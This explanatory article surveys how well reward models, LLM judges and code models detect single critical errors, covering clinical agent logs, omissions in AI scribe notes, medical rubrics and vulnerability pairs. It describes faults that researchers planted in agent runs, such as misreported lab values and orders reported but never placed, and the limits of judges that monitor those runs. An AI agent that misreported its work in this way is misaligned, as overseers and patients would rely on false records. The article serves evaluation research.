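Standard training uses only the score at the last token, although the same linear layer can produce a score at every token. The intermediate scores are mostly noise. When Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, compared the scores of paired responses at their halfway points, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored the better response higher 51.1% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

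Temporally coherent reward modeling, Nikulkov's alternative, trains each intermediate score to predict the final one. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K is the final score, the method adds two penalties to the usual loss:

lookahead: the sum of (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness: the sum of (r_(k−1) − r_k)²

In each term, training holds the later score fixed and adjusts the earlier score to match it. The best prediction under the lookahead penalty is the average final reward across all the ways the response might continue. The Llama model's accuracy halfway through a response rose to 84.7%, while its accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same (92.5%, against 92.6%).

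One test asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The response had 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's scores fluctuated throughout, but the new model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as the later numbers were correct. This kind of scoring could help a reviewer find the error in a minimal pair. The model reads from left to right, so the scores for the two paracetamol answers must be identical until the dose, and a sudden drop at "8,000" would mark the error.

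The partial recovery is a drawback because a policy normally trains on the final score, and correct advice after a wrong dose could offset much of the drop. The smoothness penalty also discourages large changes in score from one token to the next, including the change that a single decisive number should cause. Nikulkov acknowledges this trade-off and gives the penalty a small weight.

So far, the method has been better at making intermediate scores meaningful than at catching more errors. On the factuality questions in *RewardBench 2*, the Llama model scored 60.0%, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary version. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a version trained on math scored 44.9 out of 100 and one trained on general preferences scored 23.7. A model of similar size trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5.

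A missing warning is even harder to locate, because no token contains the error. Nikulkov found that scores often jump at the marker that ends a response, because the missing information could still appear until then. So if the model penalises an answer at all for omitting the four-hour gap between doses, the score may drop only at the end, which doesn't show what is missing.

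## Can a language model acting as judge catch a single clinical error?

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a judge can reason in writing before it decides and compare an answer with other material, such as a patient's record. Researchers have tested both abilities by planting single errors in clinical texts and in the logs of clinical AI agents. In these tests, the material available to the judge mattered far more than the wording of its instructions, and missing information was much harder to catch than wrong information.

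### Planting faults in an agent's work

An AI agent in a hospital looks up laboratory results, records measurements and orders drugs. A judge may then read the log to decide whether the agent acted safely. In November 2026, Ghafouri tested such judges on MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system with 100 anonymised patients and 300 tasks written by physicians. Only three of the tasks required a drug order, so Ghafouri added 15 in which a patient needed magnesium or potassium.

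Two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) attempted every task twice. Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checked each step, and used scripted runs where the models had produced no suitable run. From the resulting 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 copies with a single fault each, such as a dose ten times too high or a deleted laboratory check, and another 60 with harmless edits, such as fields in a different order.

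Six open-weight judges read every run separately, with four levels of evidence. The table shows their average results when they were instructed to examine each step. Discrimination is calculated from the judges' flags, so a score of 0 is chance level.

| What the judge sees | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
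| Also the agent's requests and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The final answer stayed the same in about three-quarters of the faulty copies, so a judge that saw only the answer couldn't detect those faults, as in Mohammadi's customer-support test. Discrimination was also zero where the answer did change, because a judge can't know that a reported potassium level is wrong without the record. The same judges flagged more than half of the correct runs.

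With the full log, overall discrimination was 0.75. The agent's reasoning didn't improve overall discrimination, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 for values the agent had misreported, possibly because the reasoning can repeat the false value. When the evidence stayed the same, changing the instructions changed discrimination by at most 0.10, even when the new instructions were a detailed safety checklist. The harmless edits had little effect, so the judges weren't just reacting to signs of editing.

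### Which faults the judges caught

Detection varied widely by fault. These are the percentages of faulty copies that each evaluator flagged:

| Fault | Copies | Average judge | Majority of the six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
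| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All faults | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

Five of the six judges caught all nine overdoses. The sixth, MedGemma 27B, missed four. MedGemma is Google's Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training, and the general model missed none, so the extra training didn't help here and may have done harm, though nine cases are too few to be sure. The errors in these cases were also very large, so this test doesn't show whether judges would notice a smaller one, such as the wrong paracetamol answer, which only doubles the limit.

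Misreported values were the hardest faults to catch, even though the judges could see both numbers. For example, the record might give a potassium level of 3.1 and the agent's answer 4.1. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record but hadn't treated this as a reason to flag the run. That may be easier to fix than a failure to notice the error.

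Discrimination was 0.22 higher for wrong patients, doses and units than for skipped checks and orders that the agent never placed. Ghafouri had expected the opposite, that wrong values would be harder to catch than missing actions.

### Adding a rule-based checker

The last column of the table shows the results of an ordinary program that uses the full health record to check that the agent chose the right patient, looked up the required results before ordering, calculated the dose correctly and reported values that the record supports. The program missed every wrong code and most wrong units, while a majority of the judges caught all of these errors. It did better on missing steps and misreported values.

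A system that flags a run when either the checker or a majority of the judges flags it would catch 97% of the faults. For every type of fault except misreported values, either the checker or the majority caught every copy, so the dozen or so faults the system would miss must all be misreported values. Combining different kinds of evaluator helped more than adding judges, because the judges tended to miss the same faults. All six judges together reached a discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone.

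The 97% has no matching false-alarm rate for the combined system, because every correct run had to pass the checker to enter the study, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. On 587 ordinary agent runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, the checker flagged nine. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that justified the decision. The grader missed this omission, and it also passed all 38 runs from which a laboratory check had been deliberately deleted.

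Rules work well for drug orders because an order has separate fields for the dose and the unit. A rule against adult paracetamol doses above 4,000 mg a day would be simple to apply to an order. To check a chatbot's answer, a program would first have to work out which number is the daily limit and whom it applies to.

### Why most warnings are wrong when faults are rare

A high detection rate doesn't guarantee that a warning is usually right. That also depends on the prevalence p, the share of runs that contain a fault. If s is a judge's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

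P(fault | warning) = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)].

Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the faulty runs and about 3% of the correct ones. Suppose it judges 10,000 runs, of which 1% are faulty. It would flag 85 of the 100 faulty runs and, if the 3% comes from five false alarms among 193 correct runs, about 257 of the 9,900 correct ones. Of its 342 warnings, 85, or 25%, would be right. If 5% of the runs were faulty, it would flag 425 faulty runs and 246 correct ones, so 63% of its warnings would be right. These figures match those Ghafouri reports for the strongest judge.

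When faults are rare, false alarms matter more than recall. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the faults, more than any other judge, but flagged 14% of the correct runs. If 1% of runs had a fault, only about 6% of its warnings would be correct.

Prevalence also depends on whether the judge screens every run or only those that have already passed another test. A quarter of all the agents' unedited runs broke at least one of the checker's rules, compared with only 1.5% of the runs that the grader had accepted. If those violations are real faults, about 92% of Gemma's warnings would be right when it screens every run, but only a third would be right when it screens accepted runs.

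### When a fact is missing from the text

A skipped laboratory check is visible in an agent's log because an order appears without the lookup that should come before it, but a sentence missing from a note may leave no trace. Such omissions are common in notes by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors.

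In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested whether judges can find such gaps. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools. They designed the method they recommend, and one of the judges they tested comes from Composo's product. They have released the test pairs, the prompts and the judgments on those pairs, so others can check the results.

In 298 of their 500 pairs of notes, the flawed copy omits a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it adds or alters one. The judge reads the transcript and a single note. The researchers built eight versions of one judge by varying what it checks, whether it gives a verdict or a score, and whether it answers once or eight times. Four of the versions appear below. This time discrimination is measured by ranking, so 0.5 is chance.

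| Judge | Discrimination, added or altered facts | Discrimination, missing facts | Recall, missing facts | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only that the transcript supports the note; verdict | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also checks for missing information; verdict | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Also checks for missing information; score | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| The same, combining eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

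Across all eight versions, discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Telling the judge to look for missing information raised its recall from about 10% to 40%, but the judge then also flagged nearly a third of the complete notes.

The best version did somewhat better on clinically critical omissions, at 0.683, but was close to chance, at 0.526, when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. A judge from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap between added and missing facts, but was better at flagging single notes, with a recall of about 20% and a false-alarm rate below 4%. The researchers couldn't switch off its reasoning, so the improvement may come from the reasoning or from the model.

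### Why an absence is hard to find

A judge can check a questionable dose against the transcript, but to find a missing warning, it must first identify what warning the response should have included.

Language models struggle to identify what is missing from a text, even when they have the complete version. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. An ordinary file-comparison program can do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed lines and wrong guesses. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the three models they tested this way found nearly all of them. Across poems and code changes, those models scored about 57 points lower on missing lines than on inserted ones.

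Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, which a language model uses to connect parts of a text. At each position, the model computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every position available to it, and draws most on the positions whose keys match. Unlike an inserted line, which has its own keys, a deleted line has none in the shortened copy for a query to match.

When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look. The models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

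Judging clinical notes is harder because the note and the transcript use different words. A good note also leaves out much of the conversation, and no one can mark an omission without already knowing where it is.

Fox and colleagues tried to solve the problem with better prompts. Their product's judge had been instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction didn't help, and recall on notes with missing facts went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an explicit instruction to report omissions raised recall to 25.6%. This was an improvement, since the false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts, but discrimination was still only 0.556.

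They also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt and rewrites it using feedback on the mistakes. In the main experiment, the best rewrites brought no clear gain on new consultations. One raised discrimination by 5.2 points on the data used to select it but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on the new consultations.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

A better method is to replace "Is anything missing?" with questions about whether specific details are present. For the paracetamol answer, these would include "Does it give the maximum daily dose?" and "Does it give a minimum gap between doses?" The shortened answer clearly fails the second question.

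Fox and colleagues built a three-step pipeline to detect when a clinical note omits a fact from the transcript. A language model first extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second call removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks whether each fact is present in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of all notes with a missing fact, and 39.7% of those where the fact was critical, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Each warning names the missing fact, so a clinician can check it quickly.

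The second method uses one prompt, which GEPA had produced in an earlier experiment. It instructs the judge to list the facts and look for each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the judges had no reasoning budget and could write only 1,024 tokens. With high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens, the same prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. This method costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but returns only a score.

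In further experiments on a different set of pairs, asking for a separate verdict on each fact helped most with omissions. A plain judge had a discrimination of 0.570 on them. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, more reasoning alone raised it to 0.670, and reasoning plus the list raised it to 0.699. A simpler pipeline that asked for a verdict on each fact reached 0.786.

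Averaging the separate verdicts loses much of the gain. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so one missing fact hardly changes the average. An embedding that averages fifty words has the same problem. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

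The researchers made the test by listing facts from transcripts, which might give an unfair advantage to a method that also lists facts. They respond that a similar method with different prompts ranked the pairs just as well. Fox, the lead author and a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. This is limited evidence, because the reviewer was an author and ten selected disagreements don't measure overall accuracy.

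Both methods fail when the note repeats the missing fact elsewhere. The pipeline caught none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt caught four. These gaps are often less serious because a careful reader could still find the information. The pipeline is also worse than an ordinary judge at catching false additions, since an invented symptom doesn't remove any of the listed facts. A developer would need a second judge to catch false additions.

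Results on real notes were less clear. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, including 87 with an omission verified by a panel of models. The single prompt caught 85.1% of those but also flagged 44.2% of the notes that the panel had cleared. With a new threshold, it caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The 87 notes came from a larger collection of 565, which suggests a prevalence of about 15%. At that prevalence, Bayes' rule implies that roughly half of the warnings under the new threshold would be correct.

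### Lists that someone writes in advance

Many medical benchmarks already use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that experts or a language model write for each question and a judge checks one at a time. Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into medical answers and found that the rubric score usually didn't change. Discrimination by ranking was 0.599 on HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, and near chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven.

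Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, even though the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. For paracetamol, for example, a criterion such as "states the maximum daily dose" gives credit for 8,000 mg. The rubric has to specify 4,000 mg to catch the error, and its author can't anticipate every number or extra claim that a model might get wrong.

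In a separate experiment with very specific rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts. Discrimination on the hardest errors fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs. Stronger judges can't fully make up for a missing criterion. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded about 2,000 HealthBench pairs, ties were still the most common result.

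Another approach is to split the answer into claims and search for evidence on each. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, excluding pairs where the error was an omission. The system picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, or about 78% of all pairs. It also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the warnings may have been correct.

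A list drawn from a trusted source can reveal what the answer leaves out, but the judge may still miss a false addition. If the list is drawn from the answer itself, the judge can use it to find a false claim but not an omitted warning, because the list covers only what the answer says.

### Stronger judges and specialised training

The judges in the agent study were fairly small, and Fox and colleagues ran most of theirs without reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 judges, including larger commercial models, on 6,500 chains of medical reasoning with planted errors. Physicians reviewed the errors, and each judge labeled every step as right or wrong.

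GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 75.4 out of 100, and found 79.0% of the faulty steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 41.5%. QwQ-32B, an open model, found 85.7% but accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the same chains. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the newest models tested, and stronger ones have come out since.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 6,870 similar questions. Its overall score was 86.6, well above GPT-5.4's, and it raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of the correct chains. Its recall still depended on the kind of error:

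| Planted error | Faulty steps found |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Missing prerequisite step | 53.4% |

The training and test errors came from the same process, so the 97.5% may partly reflect the model's familiarity with how the researchers alter numbers. Familiarity explains the gap between the rows less well, because the model trained on all three kinds of error. Including chains with missing safety checks in the training data raised recall on those errors by 20 points, compared with training on the same number of other examples, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on correct chains by 1.6 points.

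### How doctors compare

Doctors miss planted errors too. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of clinical texts, about half of which contain one wrong statement, such as an incorrect diagnosis or drug. Two doctors judged whether each text had an error and were right 79.6% and 71.6% of the time. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 70.2% of the time. The doctors read only 569 of the 925 test texts, so the second doctor's small lead over Claude may not mean much. Always answering "error" would have been right 51.3% of the time.

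MEDEC contains no omissions, so it is useful for checking the other half of the Composo study. The best of the eight ordinary judges caught 51.3% of the errors in a sample of 300 MEDEC texts, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. It did far better than it had on missing facts, even though it had no transcript to compare the text with.

The closest human comparison for omissions is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, the reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and roughly the same share of the omissions. Unlike the model judges, they weren't noticeably worse at catching one than the other.

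The best methods for finding omissions in clinical notes have recall in about the same range, at 25% to 37%. The tasks differ too much to rank the results directly, and the physicians had no source document to check against. Other published detection rates for human reviewers go as high as 92%, but the higher rates come from easier tasks. A doctor who approves an AI draft may therefore catch some errors that a judge misses, but the Biro study gives little reason to rely on that approval alone.

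## Can models tell safe code from code with one dangerous line?

Clinical researchers have to plant their errors, but programmers create a minimal pair almost every time they repair a security flaw. The project's history keeps the function from before and after the repair, and the two often differ by only a line or two. Here is an invented function in the programming language C that looks up a score in a list of ten:

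```
int get_score(int scores[10], int i) {
    return scores[i];
}
```

C numbers the positions in the list from 0 to 9 and doesn't check that a position exists. If i is 12, the function returns whatever the computer happens to keep in memory just after the list, which could be part of a password. The repair is one extra line before the return:

```
    if (i < 0 || i > 9) return -1;
```

These two functions differ only in the safety-critical detail, whereas the code answers in RM-Bench are separate attempts at a problem. The flaw is a piece of missing code, as it often is in real vulnerabilities. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, studied 1,000 real pairs of flawed and repaired functions, and the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of them.

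### PrimeVul and its four outcomes

The best-known collection of paired vulnerable and repaired functions is PrimeVul, which Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They started from four older datasets in which every function changed by a security repair was labelled vulnerable. Many of those functions had changed only to fit the repair elsewhere, and manual checks found 25% to 60% of the labels correct. In PrimeVul, a function counts as vulnerable only if the repair changed no other function, or if the public record of the flaw identifies it. The team then matched 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, keeping only pairs that shared at least 80% of their text.

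A model reads one function at a time and calls it vulnerable or safe, so each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | StarCoder2 | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2.3% | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Both called vulnerable | 8.2% | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Both called safe | 88.3% | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Reversed | 1.2% | 8.3% | 24.7% |

StarCoder2, an open model trained on PrimeVul, had an accuracy of 97.0% on the full test set. But 97.3% of the functions in that set are safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have been more accurate while getting no pairs right. All five open models that the team trained had accuracies of about 97% and got between 1% and 3% of pairs right. Training one of them to move the vectors of vulnerable and safe functions farther apart raised the share of pairs it got right only from 1.6% to 2.3%.

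GPT-4 scored below random guessing despite reasoning step by step, but that comparison is a little unfair. A model that flags every function with the same probability p, regardless of the code, gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses just as many, or 25% of each when p is 0.5. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives zero for any such model. This measure is the same as paired discrimination by flags, and for GPT-4 it is 0.129 − 0.083, or about +0.05. GPT-4 was slightly better than chance at telling the versions apart, but it got fewer pairs right than random guessing would because it usually gave both versions the same verdict.

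### One function at a time in 2026

Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 68 models single functions with no other code from the program. These are the results for three well-known ones, all of which have since had successors:

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | +0.16 |
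| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | +0.09 |

On a separate sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs, the three models got 18%, 9% and 8% right, so two of them did no better than GPT-4 had in 2024. Of the 68 models, 37 showed no statistically significant ability to tell safe code from vulnerable code.

A model can get a respectable F1, the usual score, without telling safe code from dangerous code. F1 combines recall with the share of warnings that are right, so a model that flags everything in a balanced test gets 0.67. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 on five of the study's six collections of pairs, but it got only 8% to 12% of the pairs right on those five.

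Nearly all the models gave the two versions the same verdict more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the verdict depends mostly on the code the two versions share. The models' internal vectors do contain some trace of the difference. When the two versions were about equally long, a linear probe typically ranked the vulnerable one as more suspect in 78% of pairs. The written verdicts of the six models compared in this way did so in 50% to 57% of all pairs. But where the repair had removed code instead of adding it, the probe's figure fell to about 55%. The probe may detect only added checks, not whether the code is safe.

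### Can anyone decide from the function alone?

The missing check in get_score is harmless if every caller ensures that i is between 0 and 9, but a reader who sees only the function can't know whether they do. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) argue that this makes the usual test ill-defined. Two security researchers examined 300 functions that three older datasets labelled vulnerable. Only 151 actually caused a flaw, and the researchers needed to see something outside the function to confirm each one. One of these functions divides by a number that its caller supplies, so it crashes only if some caller can supply zero.

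PrimeVul draws on two of those three datasets, and Ding and colleagues warned that judging a lone function may be impossible. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this is true by asking Claude Opus 4.8 whether 138 vulnerable PrimeVul functions could be judged from their own code. It answered no for 99 (72%). A model that got the other 28% of pairs right and gave both functions in each remaining pair the same verdict would score 28%. In the same study, Opus 4.7 read functions in isolation and got 27.3% of pairs right. Nobody checked whether those were the decidable pairs, but this low score may be close to what careful reading can achieve on this test.

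The objection is much weaker when an evaluator can see both versions, because get_score with the check is at least as safe as get_score without it, whatever the callers do. PrimeVul doesn't allow that comparison, and a test that did would have its own shortcut, since picking the longer function would usually be right.

Another option is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with findings that depend on context. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) takes this approach. For get_score, a finding might be "unsafe if a caller can pass a number above 9". This is true of the first version but not the repaired one, which makes it possible to tell them apart again. Someone still has to check whether such a caller exists.

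### Reading the rest of the program

An agent can look for that caller itself by searching the project and reading the functions that call the suspicious one or are called by it. *VULPO* (2025) gives an example in which a function uses a helper's result without checking that the helper succeeded. A small model, Qwen3-4B, consistently classified such code as safe. It detected the flaw once the prompt included the code of the helper, which can return nothing when memory runs out.

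*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 PrimeVul pairs between August and October 2026. One agent lists suspicious statements, and a second investigates each one, then confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. Both can read and search the project but can't run it. A function counts as vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one statement.

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed | Discrimination |
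|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 51.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | +0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.5% | 54.0% | 10.0% | 6.5% | +0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 4.5% | +0.22 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 23.5% | 18.0% | 53.5% | 5.0% | +0.19 |

This is a large improvement on GPT-4's 12.9% and +0.05, though the samples differ and GPT-4 had no tools. Most of the improvement comes from recognising more of the vulnerable functions, of which Opus 5.5 flagged 94% and GPT-4 flagged 67%. Opus 5.5 also flagged 54% of the repaired functions, compared with 63% for GPT-4. At these rates, if 3% of the functions in a project were vulnerable, only about one in twenty of Opus 5.5's warnings would be right.

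*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a higher figure, with 64% of PrimeVul pairs correct. As Pinzger and colleagues point out, the paper's system first writes a specification for the code from both functions of the test pair and the public description of the flaw, so the answer enters the specification.

Some of the warnings about repaired code may be justified. According to *From SFT to RL* (2026), labeling a function "repaired" means only that the known flaw is gone, and the function may have others. Wang and Huang found that 17 of the 97 warnings counted as false alarms for their system pointed to real security concerns.

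Pinzger and colleagues also scored their pairs in a way that allows for this. A warning about the repaired version counts as wrong only if it describes the flaw that the repair removed, and a warning about the vulnerable version must explain the flaw correctly. Opus 5.5 got 75.5% of pairs right by this standard. This is probably the better measure of whether a model notices the one line that matters, although another language model judged the explanations and the scoring ignores unrelated false alarms. The agent still failed on about a quarter of the pairs despite having access to the whole project, so a lack of context can't be the only problem.

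Access to context also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well. Li and colleagues tested an existing agent, JitVul, which can look up a function's callers and the functions it calls, and it got 5.1% of pairs right. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to query a map of the program. It got 27.7% of pairs right when rewarded only for correct verdicts, and 37.8% when also rewarded for naming the type of flaw and citing the same evidence as a stronger model. Opus 4.7 got only 27.3% of pairs right, but the two models had similar accuracy on single functions (63.3% for the small model and 62.1% for Opus 4.7), which implies discrimination of about +0.27 and +0.24. The small model gave the same verdict to both versions less often, so it got more pairs right and also reversed more of them.

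### Running the code

If an agent can also run the program, it can test a suspicion. For get_score, it could call the function with i set to 12 under a sanitizer, a tool that reports when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. The sanitizer reports an error in the first version, while the repaired one returns −1, so the agent can tell them apart without judging the text of the code. A run without an error doesn't prove that the code is safe, however, because the agent may have chosen the wrong input.

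Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, used this method to check their labels. They collected 265 changes that had introduced flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. For most, they ran the same input on the program before the change, after the change and after the later repair, and required that only the middle version fail. People decided the 48 cases that automatic checks couldn't settle.

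Agents then reviewed each change with access to the rest of the project, and had to explain the flaw to get credit. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2% and Opus 5.5 74.0%, while the weakest of the eight models found 32.5%. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation, so a test that scored only the location would have counted those as successes.

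The repaired versions give some evidence about whether agents can tell safe code from flawed code. When an agent's only finding on the flawed version was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when the finding was wrong. In the other cases where the finding was correct, the agent still reported something. The study doesn't show how often those reports repeated the old flaw, because its judge gives no credit for a flaw that is no longer there, however the agent describes it.

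Results on repair tasks are higher still, but they measure a different skill. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in an older benchmark, SEC-bench. For each task, the agent received a program it could run, a sanitizer report and an input that triggered the flaw, so it never had to decide whether a flaw existed. It may also have memorised some of the published repairs. In addition, a repair that blocks one input can leave the flaw open to other inputs or break other parts of the program. The system in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) guards against such breakage by also requiring a repair to pass the program's functional tests.

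An agent can therefore be good at finding flaws without being good at telling vulnerable code from its repaired version. In Pinzger and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 flagged 187 vulnerable functions and 108 repaired ones. If it could have tried to trigger each suspected flaw, it would have discarded the false alarms, along with any real flaws it failed to trigger. Its warnings would have become far more reliable even if it read code no better. None of these studies ran the same agent on the same pairs with and without execution, so they don't show how much of the recent success comes from reading code and how much from running it.

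Evaluators can't safely test medical advice by trying it, the way they can run code with a sanitizer. To catch the error in the 8,000 mg answer, they have to recognise it by reading or look up the dose in a trusted source.

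## Can an evaluator also be too sensitive to small changes?

An evaluator that lowered its score after every edit would catch the 8,000 mg answer, but it would also penalise an answer that gives the paracetamol limit as "4 g". These invented scores, out of 10, show the possible combinations:

| Evaluator | 4,000 mg | 4 g | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Excessively invariant | 9 | 9 | 9 |
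| Oversensitive | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Both faults | 9 | 3 | 9 |

An evaluator is oversensitive if it changes the score when the meaning is the same, and excessively invariant if it keeps the score when the meaning has changed. A test needs both harmful and harmless edits, because with only harmful edits it can't distinguish an oversensitive evaluator from a good one, and with only harmless edits it gives an excessively invariant evaluator full marks. An evaluator can also have both faults, and cosine similarity behaves much like this when it ranks a near-copy with a false fact above a faithful rewrite.

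### Why curing one fault can cause the other

The theory comes from image classification, where researchers had worried mostly about oversensitivity, because changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that a network can also be insensitive to large changes. They built a network that can run backwards, reconstructing an image from the network's final numbers. Only some of these numbers determine the label. The researchers combined the label-determining numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first.

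They put much of the blame on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, because it doesn't push a network to use more features once a few are enough to predict the label. In one experiment, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors with the pixel present but mislabelled 73.8% of images without it. It had become too sensitive to the pixel and not sensitive enough to the digit's shape. The Bradley–Terry loss is a form of cross-entropy, so a reward model could learn to rely on layout in the same way.

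Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a defence against oversensitivity can cause excessive invariance. The defence trains a classifier to give the same label to every input within distance ε of an example x. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label, and suppose that some harmless variant of x is farther from x than ε*.

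No value of ε prevents both kinds of error. If ε is smaller than ε*, the training doesn't cover the harmless variant, and the classifier may still mislabel it. If ε is large enough to cover the harmless variant, it also covers the nearer input whose true label has changed, so the classifier learns to ignore a change that matters.

In text, the number of changed characters can replace pixel distance. Turning "4,000 mg" into "8,000 mg" changes one character, while turning it into "4 g", which is the same dose, deletes five. Any limit that allows changing the text to "4 g" also allows changing it to the wrong dose.

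Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect measure of distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as the original task. If every harmless variant were closer to an example than every harmful one, a program could store one labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest. For the paracetamol answers, the measure itself would have to account for which doses are dangerous.

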